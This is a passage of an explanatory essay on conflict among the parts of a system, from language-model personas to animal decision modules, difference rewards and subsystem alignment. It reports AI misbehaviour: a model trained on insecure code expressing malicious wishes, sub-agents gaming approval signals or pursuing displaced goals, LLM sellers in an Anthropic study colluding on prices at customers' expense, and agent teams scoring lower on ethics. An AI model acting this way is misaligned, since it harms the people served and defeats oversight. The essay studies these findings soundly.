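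They add that the model does not usually commit to one definite character. In twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a language model playing this part need not have chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, a debater in a generated text may hint that it is holding back a devastating argument, as a human opponent really could be, although the model has not yet produced one.

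The view has since expanded to cover the models that companies release. Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model, and they credit earlier writers including Shanahan's group and, in 2025, the blogger nostalgebraist. A language model first learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters by learning to predict text. Further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. This explains why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character.

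Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to discuss the goals of Linda and David, but they treat the goals of the model itself as a separate matter. They describe two opposing views of what lies behind the characters:

- On the "operating system" view, the model is like a simulation engine and has no aims of its own. David and Linda conflict only within the story, and nothing outside it supports either of them.
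- On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Two quarrelling characters would then serve the same hidden agent. There might be a real conflict between that agent and its developers, but not between the characters.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain a model's behaviour. If rival characters could influence the choice of a single word at the same time, as the components do in Lee and colleagues' pooling theory, a quarrel between them might be a conflict within the model as well as in the story. Researchers would first have to show that such components exist.

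According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, the persona selection model implies that training teaches a model to treat all the text it generates as the work of one persona. On this interpretation, the doubts and objections in a reasoning trace would belong to the Assistant, just as a person's second thoughts belong to that person. If a user asked for a debate, the Assistant, itself a character, would invent the debaters as a novelist does.

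### Two copies with separate memories, tools and budgets

Suppose a company wants to maximise its total profit and uses a language model to plan its advertising. The company asks the model for an argument between a manager who wants to promote its coffee and another who wants to promote its tea. If the model writes the whole argument in one text, the conflict is simulated. The company can make the conflict more real by first running two copies of the model, then giving them separate resources.

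The smallest step is to give each copy its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) describes an experiment with this arrangement, in which two copies of a model receive opposed personas and then discuss a dilemma. They reply at the same time, so neither has the other's current reply when writing its own. Each copy ends its replies with a label for the option it favours, which the researchers remove before passing the text to the other copy. Both copies always choose the most probable next word, so any difference between them comes from what they have read.

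Running separate copies of a model does not guarantee much disagreement. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of five copies, without opposed personas, answered 724 hard questions. With one reasoning model, a measure of agreement between pairs of copies rose from about 0.91 to 0.98 after a round of debate, so five copies provided little more independent evidence than one. With an ordinary model, it fell from about 0.96 to 0.91.

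Separate memories make a bigger difference. If only the coffee copy has read last month's sales figures, it can keep them from the tea copy. The speakers in a single text can't do this, because one process chooses both sides' words with access to everything both sides know. If the company has told each copy to maximise sales of its own product, and each reliably adapts its behaviour to that goal, the copies may have a conflict of interest. But as long as nobody acts on what they write, the conflict is *latent*, meaning that the copies cannot act on it.

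The conflict is no longer only simulated when the copies also get tools and budgets. Suppose each can spend $500, and both bid for a website's only advertising slot, which costs at least $100. If the coffee copy wins at $400 because the tea copy kept raising its bid, the company has paid $300 more than it needed to. The conflict is still specified, because the company wrote the opposed instructions, but each copy can now take actions that the other cannot prevent or reverse, such as the tea copy's bids and the coffee copy's purchase.

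Some would deny that even this is a true conflict. Both copies have the same weights, and they would change sides immediately if the company swapped their instructions and memories. Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down", and on that view the copies' stakes in coffee and tea belong only to their roles. Neither copy would have anything to protect without its instructions, unlike a lawyer, who still has a career to protect after changing sides.

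The identical weights are the weaker part of this objection, because the two copies have different instructions and memories and therefore bid differently. The point about stakes is harder to answer. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between role-playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" when the role-play has real effects, such as through a bank account. They were also writing mainly about models without further training, and they allow that such training may break down the line between simulator and character.

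Whether the copies are in true conflict therefore depends on what counts as a stake. If a copy has a stake whenever a utility function predicts what it does in new situations, experimenters can test for one. They could change the auction so that the lowest bid wins, tell the copies, and see whether both start bidding less. If a stake requires that something can go well or badly for the copy itself, separate budgets cannot create one, and the opposed growth genes in mice would not be in true conflict either.

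## The argument that an optimal system can contain conflicting agents

The coffee and tea copies have opposed utilities because the company gave them opposed instructions. Livnat and Pippenger argue that opposed utilities can also arise among parts that nobody set against each other. They treat an animal's behaviour as a map from states to responses and limit how much computation the animal can use to produce it. A *bounded optimum* is the best system possible within such limits. Their mathematical analysis shows that a bounded optimum can contain "selfish" agents in conflict.

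This is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't imply that most limited systems contain conflict. But it would affect how biologists interpret conflict when they find it. Livnat and Pippenger conclude that conflict can emerge within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. Imprinted genes oppose one another because selection acts on them separately, but if Livnat and Pippenger are right, conflict between the parts of a body or the members of a colony is not by itself evidence of a similar history.

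### An animal with two advisers

This example illustrates the argument but is not from the paper. An animal needs food and water, and its fitness is the lower of the two levels at the end of the day. Each morning, its food and water levels are equally likely to be 4 and 8, 8 and 4, or 6 and 6. It then has time to visit one place. The orchard adds 4 to its food level, the stream adds 4 to its water level, and the marsh adds 3 to each.

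With unlimited computation, the animal would work out its food and water levels after each possible visit and pick the place where the lower of the two was highest. It would go to the orchard when short of food, the stream when short of water, and the marsh when its levels were equal.

Now suppose the animal's brain has room for only two advisers and a selector. Each adviser has information about what every place offers, but it can rank places by just one result of a visit, either the food level or the water level. The selector can detect which level is lower, but it cannot evaluate places, so it has to follow one of the advisers. Natural selection determines what each adviser ranks by and when the selector follows it, based only on the animal's average fitness.

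| What the advisers rank by | Short of food | Short of water | Equal levels | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by food | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Both by water | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| One by food, one by water | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.33 |
| No limits | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.33 |

The best brain within the limits has one adviser of each kind. The food adviser always recommends the orchard and the water adviser always recommends the stream, so no place is best for both. They also adapt to new situations. If the orchard were bare, the food adviser would recommend the marsh, which would then offer the most food. The conflict is emergent, since advisers that always agreed were also possible, and selection eliminated them only because they made the animal less fit.

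The advisers would still disagree if they shared information, unlike the two sensors that reported different sides. The food adviser would recommend the orchard even if it received a signal that the animal was dying of thirst.

### The premises and the objections to them

The argument has four premises:

1. Selection acts only on the performance of the whole system.
2. The parts of the system are limited in what they can compute.
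3. The best system within those limits can contain parts that behave selfishly, meaning that each acts as if it had a utility different from the design objective.
4. The utilities of two such parts can be opposed.

It follows that conflict can emerge in a system that selection has shaped only as a whole.

Relaxing the limits on the advisers does not necessarily remove the conflict. In the example, an adviser can rank places only by food or only by water, which could be seen as largely building the conflict in, although the rule also permits two advisers that agree. Suppose an adviser can also rank places by the total of the two levels, in which case it always recommends the marsh. Two such advisers give an average fitness of 7.67, which is better than the food and water advisers achieve together. But the best pair, with an average of 8, combines one adviser that ranks by the total with one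 that ranks by food or by water. These two also have a conflict of interest, because one does best at the marsh and the other at the orchard or the stream.

The conflict becomes unnecessary if an adviser can rank places by the lower of the two levels. One such adviser achieves 8.33 alone, and adding a second doesn't improve the result. A critic could therefore say that the argument depends on a shortage of computing power and doesn't apply to a mind that has enough. But Livnat and Pippenger's claim is explicitly about limited systems, and every physical system has limits. Whether the argument applies depends on how demanding the task is compared with the computation available. The example also doesn't show whether ranking by the lower of two levels is much harder for real neurons than ranking by one level, which is an empirical question.

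The limits also have to stop the advisers from making deals. Suppose that when the levels are equal, the selector follows each adviser half the time. The food and water levels then each end at 10 or 6, averaging 8. If the animal went to the marsh instead, both levels would end at 9. Both advisers would therefore do better by agreeing to recommend the marsh on those days, and the animal would do as well as it could with unlimited computation. Wentworth and Lorell expect real sub-agents to make this kind of contract. The loss from the conflict persists only if the brain lacks the capacity to find and enforce it.

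Another objection is that the advisers' utilities are optional, since a table listing a destination for each state would describe the whole brain without mentioning agents. But this table would make worse predictions in new situations. If the orchard were bare, it would still predict that a hungry animal goes there, while the description with advisers would correctly predict that the animal goes to the marsh.

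A description in which both advisers have the same utility but different beliefs is harder to rule out. Suppose the food adviser ranks places by the lower of the two levels but always takes the water level to be 100. It would make the same recommendations as an adviser that ranks by food alone. An experimenter could tell the two apart if evidence could change the adviser's belief about water. Otherwise, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, though only one of them contains a conflict of interest. Calling the adviser selfish therefore requires counting a permanent bias as part of its utility. There is a case for doing so, because anyone dealing with the adviser usually cares most about whether it can be persuaded, and it can't. But someone who insists that conflict must involve different goals could reasonably refuse.

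A part can be useful to the whole and still be selfish, in the sense that its utility is opposed to another part's, just as opposing lawyers can both contribute to an accurate verdict. The water adviser is biased, but without it the animal's average fitness would fall from 7.33 to 6. The difference between a specialist that shares the animal's goal and one that doesn't would appear if the parts gained new powers. Suppose the food adviser could change the selector's reading of the food level. An adviser that shared the animal's goal would leave the reading alone, but one that used every means available to get more food would make the animal seem short of food every day, and average fitness would fall to 6.

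### Why the best limited system still makes mistakes

The animal with food and water advisers never goes to the marsh when its levels of both are equal, although both advisers have information about what the marsh offers. This is an example of what Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, call a systematic mistake, which is repeatable and predictable within a given organism and isn't due to uncertainty or lack of information. They modelled decision-making networks with many components, like the neurons in a brain. They showed that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on a network's complexity, the best possible network makes systematic mistakes.

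A standard counting argument helps explain why such a result is plausible. Suppose an animal receives ten yes-or-no signals and must respond with a yes or a no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of signals, and a task assigns the correct response to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tasks. Suppose also that the animal is controlled by a network of 50 components, each of which receives two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible rules for combining them. Each input can come from one of the ten signals or from an earlier component, so each component has fewer than 16 × 60 × 60 = 57,600 possible settings. This allows fewer than 57,600⁵⁰, or about 2⁷⁹¹, different networks, which can perform at most one in 2²³³ of the tasks perfectly.

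Allowing a few errors does not change this much. Each network can perform about 2¹⁹² tasks with at most 30 errors, so all the networks together can do this for at most 2⁹⁸³ tasks, less than one in a trillion of all possible tasks. For nearly every task, then, even the best network of this size responds wrongly to more than 30 of the 1,024 combinations. It makes these errors despite receiving all ten signals, and it repeats them whenever the same combinations recur.

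The count gives equal weight to every possible task, and most of these have no pattern. The tasks that animals face have many regularities that a small network can exploit. For example, a berry that was safe yesterday is usually safe today. So we can't infer from a result about almost all tasks how often real animals make such mistakes. Livnat and Pippenger combine their result with empirical evidence to suggest only that violations of rationality in humans and animals are consistent with natural selection, because selection operates under constraints.

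Systematic mistakes also do not require conflict, since a single circuit with too few components would make them. The 2008 result shows that the best limited system usually falls short of an unlimited one, which supports the premise that limits matter. It does not show how often the best limited system contains parts with opposed utilities.

### Minds that can value only aspects of an outcome

An informal argument starts from limits on thought rather than on circuits. A complete future state of the world is too complicated to think about, so nobody can have a preference about one. People can only evaluate thoughts, each of which picks out some aspects of a possible future. For example, someone considering a job in another city may find the same future attractive when thinking about the work and unattractive when thinking about the friends they would leave behind. If each thought also leads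 to plans, so that the person looks for flats in the new city and then for reasons to decline the offer, they may behave as if two agents were taking turns.

The advisers that can rank places only by food or only by water are a simple version of this. But a person whose attention moves between work and friends may only be gathering considerations for a single decision. If so, the pull in each direction would end once the decision took both into account, whereas the argument requires the opposing preferences to persist after the decision.

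*towards sub agent dynamics and conflict*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary man called Bob who has to choose between his concern for animals and politeness to his family. Whichever he chooses, he feels guilty about the preference that lost, which leads him to satisfy it in some other way. He may donate to an animal welfare charity, or make up for his rudeness by being especially warm to his family. This differs from the air conditioner that runs against a heater, because Bob finds another way to satisfy the losing preference. However, a single agent who cared about both animals and family would also donate if a donation were a cheap way to help animals. Guilt might remind this agent that something it values still needs attention.

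Another post, *Selection processes for subagents*, lists limits that might favour separate agents inside one system. One is a limit on circuit depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, which would favour agents that work in parallel. For example, an animal that sees a predator approaching may not know yet whether it is strong enough to fight. If it has little time, it could prepare plans for fighting and fleeing at once, then use the appropriate one. The two planners would have different targets, but once the animal knew how strong the predator was, they would conflict only if each kept promoting its own plan. The post also suggests that a limit on complexity could favour splitting a goal into pieces. It does not prove that selection would produce such agents.

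### Modular and unitary minds

*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) gives a different evolutionary reason for inner conflict. It compares two ways of building a decision-maker from three modules. In the *unitary* architecture, all three modules connect directly to one another and together produce one response. In the *modular hierarchical* architecture, two advisory modules have no direct connection to each other. Each recommends an action, and a motivational module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action.

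For example, suppose the best time for an animal to spend foraging is 10 minutes. A mutation has changed one adviser's recommendation to 16 minutes, while the other still recommends 10. A motivational module with a reference of 12 minutes picks 10, because 12 is closer to 10 than to 16, so the mutation has no effect on behaviour. If a further mutation moved the reference to 14 minutes, the animal would forage for 16.

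If the three modules have *m*₁, *m*₁′ and *m*₂ harmful mutations, all *m*₁ + *m*₁′ + *m*₂ of them affect the response of a unitary brain. In a modular brain, the number that affect the response is at most the largest of *m*₁, *m*₁′ and *m*₂. For example, if each module has one harmful mutation, all three affect a unitary brain's response, but at most one affects a modular brain's.

Bisin and Iantchev assume that harmful mutations are more common than reversals, that too many mutations kill, and that animals mate with others of their own type. They then compare how fast populations with each architecture grow in the long run. Their first proposition is that in a stable environment the modular population always has the higher growth factor, even if both kinds of brain use the same amount of energy.

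A simplified version shows how the comparison works. Let *x* be the number of animals without a mutation and *y* the number with one, and suppose that a second mutation is fatal. The numbers in the next generation are

*x*′ = (1 − *q*)*G*₀*x* + *rG*₁*y*

*y*′ = *qG*₀*x* + (1 − *q* − *r*)*G*₁*y*

where *q* is the probability of a new harmful mutation, *r* is the probability of a reversal, and *G*₀ and *G*₁ are the average numbers of offspring for animals with no mutation and with one. Take *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.01 and *G*₀ = 1.1. If one mutation lowers a unitary animal's offspring to *G*₁ = 1.0, its population eventually stays the same size. A single mutation does no harm to a modular animal, so *G*₁ = 1.1, and its population eventually grows by about 2% per generation. This advantage depends on reversals. With *r* = 0, both populations have a long-run growth factor of 0.99.

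The full proof uses a matrix of such coefficients for each architecture. As Bisin and Iantchev explain, every entry in the modular matrix is at least as large as the matching entry in the unitary one, and its largest eigenvalue, which determines long-run growth, is larger. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a unitary brain has no protection against mutations. A fully connected brain with some spare circuits might do better.

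Bisin and Iantchev also use "internal conflict" in a weaker sense than a conflict of interest. Their advisers conflict when they recommend different actions, but an adviser has only a reference action and no utility, so it would not look for another way to get the animal to forage for 16 minutes. The conflict resembles a disagreement between an aircraft's main computer and a faulty backup. Bisin and Iantchev find that in a stable environment, such conflict would exist in much of the population but would change the behaviour of only a trivial fraction. Selection favours having a second adviser even though the two disagree when one of them goes wrong.

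Disagreement becomes useful in their model when the environment fluctuates in ways the animals cannot detect. An adviser that is wrong about the usual conditions may be right about unusual ones, so it helps if some animals follow it. Suppose animals that stay near a river leave 2 offspring in dry years and 0.5 in wet years, and animals that wander leave 0.5 in dry years and 2 in wet years. The two kinds of year are equally common, and no animal can predict which is coming. A population that always stays near the river doubles in dry years and halves in wet ones, so it doesn't grow in the long run. If half the animals in every generation stay and half wander, the population grows by 25% every year. Each animal expects 1.25 offspring in either population, so the benefit goes to the lineage and not to any particular animal. A population of unitary animals with different fixed habits could get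 the same benefit without internal conflict.

Fluctuations also give the unitary architecture an advantage, because its extra connections let it distinguish between states of the environment more finely. But these connections use energy. Bisin and Iantchev show that above a critical level of precision, the modular brain still does better, because the energy it saves outweighs the accuracy it loses.

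Livnat and Pippenger accept that the inner conflict in their model can be seen as a *kludge*, an adaptation that compensates for a basic design flaw without removing it, but they deny that a design flaw causes the conflict. Evolution could connect the advisers in their model, but sufficiently advanced organisms would do worse if it did. They also contrast their model with earlier ones in economics. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, and later Nick Netzer, explained multiple selves as responses to particular choices that human ancestors faced. In their explanation, the selves did not conflict under those conditions, so present-day conflict is a leftover. In a 2006 model by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, conflict is useful because cognitive limits prevent an animal from observing its environment perfectly. That explanation is closer to Livnat and Pippenger's because it also depends on limits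 inside the animal.

### Conflict that improves a group's decisions

Conflict can also improve a collective result when the parts are whole animals. *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* (Brush, Krakauer and Flack, 2018) models how a group of primates works out which of its members are powerful. Pairs of animals gradually gather noisy evidence about which of them is the better fighter, then decide which will be dominant. The model combines all the pairs' decisions into a ranking of power in the group. Brush and colleagues measured the ranking's accuracy by how much information it contained about the animals' true fighting abilities.

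They found that conflicts of interest between the animals can make the ranking more accurate, which benefits all of them, and that changing how much the animals lose by waiting for a decision changes the resulting power structure. These findings may be related. An animal that would rather not be subordinate has a reason to hold out for more evidence before it gives way, and decisions based on more evidence tend to be more accurate. If the animal loses a lot by waiting, it has to settle sooner.

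The model of how each animal gathers evidence extends one that neuroscientists use for decisions in the brain, so similar principles might apply to groups of neurons. But the primates are separate individuals, and each can gain or lose from its rank. Selection on individuals gave them those interests before they formed a group. So the model is evidence that a group can make good use of conflict among its members, but not that selection for the group's accuracy alone would create the conflict.

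## How parts with different goals come to work against the whole

Whether opposed parts help or harm a system depends on both their goals and what they can do about their disagreement. Suppose an animal finds food near a predator. Approaching has a value of *f* − *d*, where *f* is the value of the food and *d* is the harm from the danger, and retreating has a value of 0. *f* is 2 or 8, *d* is 4 or 6, and all four combinations are equally likely. One part of the brain bids for approach, another bids for retreat, and the animal takes the action with the higher bid.

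Suppose first that the brain's wiring fixes the approach part's bid at *f* and the retreat part's bid at *d*.

| Food | Danger | Payoff of approaching | Higher bidder | Animal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Approach | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | Approach | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | Retreat | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | Retreat | 0 |

The animal approaches exactly when approaching pays, so its average payoff of 1.5 is the best it could get.

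We can now give each part its own utility. The approach part gets *f* when the animal approaches and 0 when it retreats. The retreat part gets *d*, the danger avoided, when the animal retreats and 0 when it approaches. The parts have a conflict of interest, since no action is best for both. But as long as the wiring fixes their bids, the conflict is latent and does not harm the animal.

This changes if each part can learn what to bid. Suppose bidding uses nothing up and bids cannot exceed 10. Bidding higher never hurts a part and sometimes helps it win, so both parts end up bidding 10 every time, and a coin toss settles the tie. The animal then approaches half the time, whatever the food and danger are. Approaching yields (4 + 2 − 2 − 4)/4 = 0 on average, so the animal also averages 0, the same as if it never went near food. The parts' utilities are the same as before, but their bids no longer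 depend on the food or the danger.

Charging for bids can fix this. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid, here out of its own reward. If the food is worth 2 and the harm from the danger is 6, an approach part that bids 10 against an honest 6 gains 2 but pays 6. If the food is worth 8, the approach part wins and keeps 2 whether it bids an honest 8 or an inflated 10. A part's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so no bid does better than an honest one. With honest bids, the animal's average returns to 1.5, although the parts still have opposite goals.

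The auction has a bad equilibrium. If the approach part always bids 10 and the retreat part always bids 0, the approach part always wins and pays nothing. The retreat part could win only by tying at 10, and would then pay 10 to avoid a danger of at most 6. Neither part gains by changing its bids alone, and the animal averages 0.

The other remedy is to reward both parts with the animal's whole payoff. Their conflict then disappears, because both do best when the animal approaches only if *f* is larger than *d*. They also don't need to bid honestly. The approach part could bid 10 for a large meal and 0 for a small one while the retreat part always bids 5, and the animal would still average 1.5. But each part's reward depends on what the other part does, so while they are learning, a part may get a reward of 4 after a bid that made no difference. Two parts can overcome this with a little experience,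 but it becomes a serious problem when there are many.

### Collectives and difference rewards

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied this problem at NASA for applications such as groups of satellites and communication networks. They define a *collective* as a system of agents that each try to maximise a *private utility*, together with a *world utility*, the design objective, that rates the behaviour of the whole. The designer's task is to choose private utilities so that agents pursuing them also raise the world utility.

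Private utilities should meet two requirements. The first is alignment. Wolpert and Tumer call an aligned private utility *factored*, meaning that it ranks an agent's own moves in the same order as the world utility does, whatever the other agents do. The approach part's utility is not factored, because when the food is worth 2 and the danger is worth −6, winning raises that part's reward by 2 but lowers the animal's payoff by 4. If every agent receives the world utility itself, alignment is automatic.

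The second requirement is *learnability*, which measures how easily an agent can detect the effect of its own moves. In simplified form,

learnability = (average change in utility when only this agent's move changes) / (average change in utility when only the other agents' moves change)

Rewarding every agent with the world utility gives low learnability in a large collective. Suppose the animal has 100 separate encounters with food and danger each day, each handled by its own pair of parts, and every part receives the day's total payoff. If the other pairs bid honestly, the sum of their 99 payoffs has a standard deviation of 16.5. Approaching a large meal raises the day's total by 3 on average. An approach part would have to try each choice on about 240 such days before the difference was twice its standard error.

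Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe utilities that meet both requirements, now usually called difference rewards. Leaving out a scaling factor, they have the form

*U*ᵢ(*z*) = *G*(*z*) − *D*(*z*₋ᵢ)

where *z* is the list of all the agents' moves, *z*₋ᵢ is the same list without agent *i*'s move, and *G* is the world utility. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so it cancels out when the agent compares two of its own moves. The agent therefore ranks them as the world utility does. A good choice of *D* also removes most of the variation that the other agents cause.

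One choice is *D* = *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), the world utility if agent *i* had made some fixed default move *c*ᵢ instead. Tumer and Wolpert call the resulting utility the Wonderful Life Utility. For the animal with 100 encounters, the default can be a bid of 0. Subtracting the payoff the animal would have had with that bid removes the other 99 encounters from an approach part's reward. The part then gets 4 or 2 for approaching a large meal and 0 for letting the animal retreat, so it can learn the right choice in a few days.

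If both parts bid honestly, the second-price auction gives them the same rewards as difference rewards would. When the food is worth 2 and the danger would do harm worth 6, the retreat part wins, avoids the harm, and is charged the other part's bid of 2, which leaves it with 4. Without its bid, the animal would have approached and got −4 instead of 0, so its difference reward is also 4. But if the other part bids dishonestly, the auction's charge is wrong, while a difference reward calculated from the animal's payoff stays aligned with that payoff.

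A default move can be a poor standard of comparison, so Tumer and Wolpert also consider subtracting the average world utility over all the moves that the agent might have made. They call this the Aristocrat Utility, and show that under mild approximations it is the most learnable difference reward. They tested it on a problem in which someone has *m* faulty measuring devices and must choose the subset whose average error is closest to zero. If *aⱼ* is device *j*'s error and *nⱼ* is 1 for a chosen device and 0 otherwise, the aim is to minimise

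|*n*₁*a*₁ + … + *nₘaₘ*| / (*n*₁ + … + *nₘ*)

A device that reads 0.4 too high and one that reads 0.3 too low average only 0.05 too high, so the value of a device depends on which others are chosen with it. Each device had a simple learning agent that decided whether to include it. Over 1,000 runs with 100 devices, agents that all received the world utility had trouble learning. A simple search that kept any random improvement did better, and agents with the Aristocrat Utility did best. With 1,000 devices, the Aristocrat Utility agents beat the search by a factor of about twenty.

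Difference rewards do not guarantee the best joint behaviour. Wolpert (2003) explains in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* that a factored system can still settle where no agent acting alone can raise the world utility, as happened with the two sensors that always turned left.

A designer also has to know, or estimate, what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. This is harder when agents act in sequence, because the later ones react to the earlier ones. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, adapted the Aristocrat Utility to such teams. If *R* is the team's reward and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the agents' actions in order, agent *k*'s credit is

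E[*R* | *a*₁, …, *aₖ*] − E[*R* | *a*₁, …, *aₖ*₋₁]

For example, suppose a team of language models that writes programs starts with a 50% chance of success. If the planner's outline raises this to 70% and the coder's draft lowers it to 60%, the planner's credit is 0.2 and the coder's is −0.1. To estimate these numbers without running the programs again, Deshmukh and colleagues fit a simple model of the reward to a single batch of attempts and sample what the later agents would have done. On Python problems, the team's regret, which is the reward it missed while learning, was 61% lower than with a method that gave every agent the same credit. On science questions, regret was 17% lower than with the best comparable alternative.

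In small teams, a shared reward may be good enough. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each cover one region of a medical image and another agent writes the report. A difference reward, calculated by removing one regional agent's output at a time, gave slightly worse clinical scores than rewarding all the agents for the finished report. The paper attributes this to noise in the difference rewards, which can outweigh their theoretical advantage of being easier to learn from.

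### When a subgoal replaces the goal

Wolpert and Tumer assume that a designer sets the private utilities. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent that has to divide its own work and may not know what goals its parts end up with. *Subsystem alignment* is their name for the problem of keeping an agent's subsystems from working against the agent or one another. They give three reasons why someone might build an agent whose subsystems conflict in these ways.

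The first is that dividing a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. In their example, an agent that designs houses should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, because it might propose a magnificent staircase that leaves no room for a kitchen. The sub-agent should care about stairs as part of a house. But if it has to understand everything about houses to do that, the agent has created a second house-designer and has not simplified the problem.

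The second reason is that a part that cannot evaluate the whole goal needs a simpler signal, such as approval from the rest of the system. It may do better by winning approval than by doing the work. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that has one subsystem for forming accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, distorting the beliefs may be easier for it than improving the world. Difference rewards avoid this problem only by evaluating the world utility every time, which a limited part may be unable to do.

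The third reason is that an engineer who doesn't know how to solve a problem may search through a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, and the search may find a program that pursues its own goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a search for something that makes pizza, which might find an optimiser whose goal is to knead dough and chop ingredients. That goal has to be useful for making pizza in the cases the search has tested, or the search would have rejected the program. But it is also likely to be simpler than the original goal, and pursuing it may not serve the original goal in new conditions.

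Testing may not reveal the difference. Demski and Garrabrant imagine looking for a program that prints only 1s, when a single 0 would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Some programs of a given length print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0. The longest such delay grows faster with program length than any function a computer can calculate, so no practical number of 1s proves that a program is safe. This is a worst case, and people can inspect real systems in other ways, but it shows why a part's past good performance is limited evidence of its goal.

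The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a related claim that subgoals delegated to subordinate agents can displace the goal they were meant to serve. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to raise money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

One objection is that a sub-agent with a narrow goal cannot displace anything unless it also has power that the rest of the system can't take back. If the staircase designer only submits drawings, the house-designer can reject them. The objection is weaker if the house-designer cannot tell good drawings from bad ones, or if the staircase designer controls the information used to judge them. In the food and danger example, the wired bids work well only because neither part can alter the other's bid. If the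 approach part could make the danger look like 0, the animal would approach every time and average 0.

A system can also pursue a subgoal without creating anything that cares about it, for example by listing many staircase designs and choosing one that fits the house. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a sufficiently powerful search tends to find agents anyway, because agents are good at solving problems. How powerful the search has to be is an empirical question that their argument doesn't settle. They also concede that treating the belief-forming and goal-pursuing subsystems as separate agents is "not particularly realistic". They think aligning subsystems may not be very difficult when people design every one of them explicitly, and they are mainly concerned about subsystems that nobody designed.

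They recommend *robustness to relative scale*, which means that a system should not depend on its parts being equally powerful. A generative adversarial network lacks this property, since training can fail if one of its two networks becomes much stronger than the other.

### Why opposed parts may fail to bargain

Parts that lose by fighting can do better by making a deal. When both parts of the animal's brain bid 10 every time, each wins half the time and gets 2.5 on average. Suppose they agree that the approach part will win when the food is worth 8 and the retreat part when it is worth 2. The approach part's average rises to 4, but the retreat part still gets 2.5, so it gains nothing by agreeing. If the retreat part also wins one in five of the times when the food is worth 8 and the harm from the danger is 6, the approach part averages 3.6, the retreat part 2.8 and the animal 1.4. All three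 then do better than when both parts always bid 10.

Economists and political scientists often explain failures to reach such deals by private information or an inability to make binding promises. As an example of private information, suppose only the approach part can sense the food. The deal then depends on its reports, and it would report a large meal every time. The animal would approach 90% of the time, and the retreat part's average would fall to 0.6. If the retreat part anticipates this, it will prefer the coin tosses. One remedy would be to limit the approach part to claiming a large meal on half of all days. It would then save its claims for the large meals, but the brain would need some way to count the claims and enforce the limit.

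The deal can also fail when both parts sense everything. Suppose the food is worth 8, the danger does 6 in harm, and the retreat part has agreed to give way. If it bids 10 instead, it wins the coin toss half the time and gains 3 on average. If the approach part then abandons the deal for good, the retreat part loses only 0.3 a day from then on, so it has a reason to keep the deal only if it counts at least ten days of future losses. A part that has learned only to win each day's contest would break the deal.

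Wentworth and Lorell's expectation that sub-agents will make contracts until they behave like a single agent therefore applies best to parts that share information and can commit to their agreements. Even when parts bargain successfully, the whole may not benefit. In the second-price auction with honest bids, each part keeps 1.5 a day on average after paying. If the parts agree to take turns winning while the other bids 0, neither pays and each gets 2.5. But the animal then approaches every second day regardless of conditions, and its average falls from 1.5 to 0.

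Language models have made deals of this kind. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a market in which three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same price. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own profit, which put the sellers in conflict. The sellers resolved this conflict at their customers' expense by coordinating prices. When they could message one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

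### Teams of AI agents with a common task

The best evidence on whether dividing up a task changes how a system pursues it comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared single language models with teams of copies of the same model, in 12 scenarios where a business goal conflicted with ethical standards. In ten of these, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted to earn more from its loans and had noticed that poorer customers were especially profitable. The scenarios were based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised.

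In each of the other two scenarios, a team of software agents wrote a program. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Shen and colleagues scored the results for business success and ethics, each from 0 to 1. In the consultancy, another language model graded the proposals, judging ethics by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's for Claude Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5.

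| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
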